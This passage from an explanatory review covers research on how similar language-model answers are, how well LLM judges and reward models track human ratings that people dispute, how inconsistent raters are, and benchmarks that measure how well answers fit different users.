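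The excess repetition is real but much smaller than the study's comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues compared these similarities with those between answers to unrelated prompts, which were about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding baseline of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8, two to three times the share in this baseline, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

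Neither study measured how varied people's answers to these prompts would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and many might choose it too. The researchers collected a small sample of human answers but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

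They also tried rewording the request, for example by asking for startling imagery without clichés. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. As with the contrasting candidates, a prompt can bring out some alternatives that a model rarely gives by default.

### How well judges track disputed ratings

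Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. Raters often disagreed. The researchers then correlated each answer's average human rating with its scores from judges and reward models. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.43 over all the answers and 0.37 over the 16% that people disagreed about most. The correlation for a reward model from the Tülu 3 project fell from 0.46 to 0.32.

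They conclude that judges and reward models are less reliable where people disagree. The evidence for GPT-4o is weak, since the disputed group has only about 120 answers and a drop of 0.07 in correlation could easily be chance. Selecting disputed answers may also lower the correlations by itself. An answer that gets many 1s and many 5s averages near 3, so the averages of disputed answers probably lie close together. That would lower a judge's correlation even if it were just as accurate on these answers as on the others.

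A judge whose scores correlate perfectly with average human ratings could still miss what matters to a minority, because an answer that half the raters give 5 and half give 1 has the same average as one that everybody gives 3.

### Real differences and unstable choices

People also disagree when they rate ordinary training data. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines repeated ratings in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. Ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings.

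People are also inconsistent when they judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who repeated a comparison preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each choice matched a person's settled preference 80% of the time, with independent errors, two choices by the same person would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so would choices by two people with identical preferences. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, only five points less. The repeat study had only 75 comparisons and used a different task, but it suggests that much everyday disagreement may come from inconsistency rather than different values.

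*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect no preference at all, so developers should establish whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine it with others. This matters because majority voting cancels random errors but also overrides groups whose preferences consistently differ from the majority's. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. To separate random errors from real differences in preference, researchers could ask the same people again and see which disagreements persist.

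### When one standard answer is enough

People who ask about a tax deadline or a Python error all want the correct answer, so more varied answers may just mean more wrong ones. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that researchers should measure and correct sameness differently for each kind of task. A model that always tells knock-knock jokes is less useful for humour, but a method that increases variety everywhere could harm tasks where users want consistency.

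There is also a practical argument for consistent preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as formatting. Clear, carefully checked preferences improved scores on every benchmark the paper used. But a benchmark that counts one answer in each pair as correct favours training on consistent preferences, and the result doesn't mean that the conflicting preferences were mistakes. The paper also questions whether a single reward model can capture the full range of human preferences.

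For advice, taste and creative work, a single standard answer serves people with less common preferences badly. The grieving user who wants a religious reply gets a secular one every time. Varying the answers at random is a poor remedy, as the 60/40 example showed. A better system would fit the answer to the person by using what they have already said, asking a question or offering a choice. Each user might then see little variety, but the model would need varied training data to learn what different users want.

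### Benchmarks that score fit to different people

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well answers fit particular users or groups. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of answers that are equally good in general, but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best current reward models struggled to choose correctly, and a reward model's score on the benchmark was a good predictor of how well it guided an assistant's answers. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests fit to different communities, and *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) examines how perceptions of safety vary with gender, race, age and education. NoveltyBench and the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* measure variety instead.

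The popular leaderboards behind the results in earlier sections include none of these tests. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard all reduce a model's performance to a general quality score, and Chatbot Arena gives each model one overall rating. A model that wins 60% of votes against another gets an Elo lead of about 70 points, whether the other 40% came from people choosing almost at random or from a group that consistently wanted something else.
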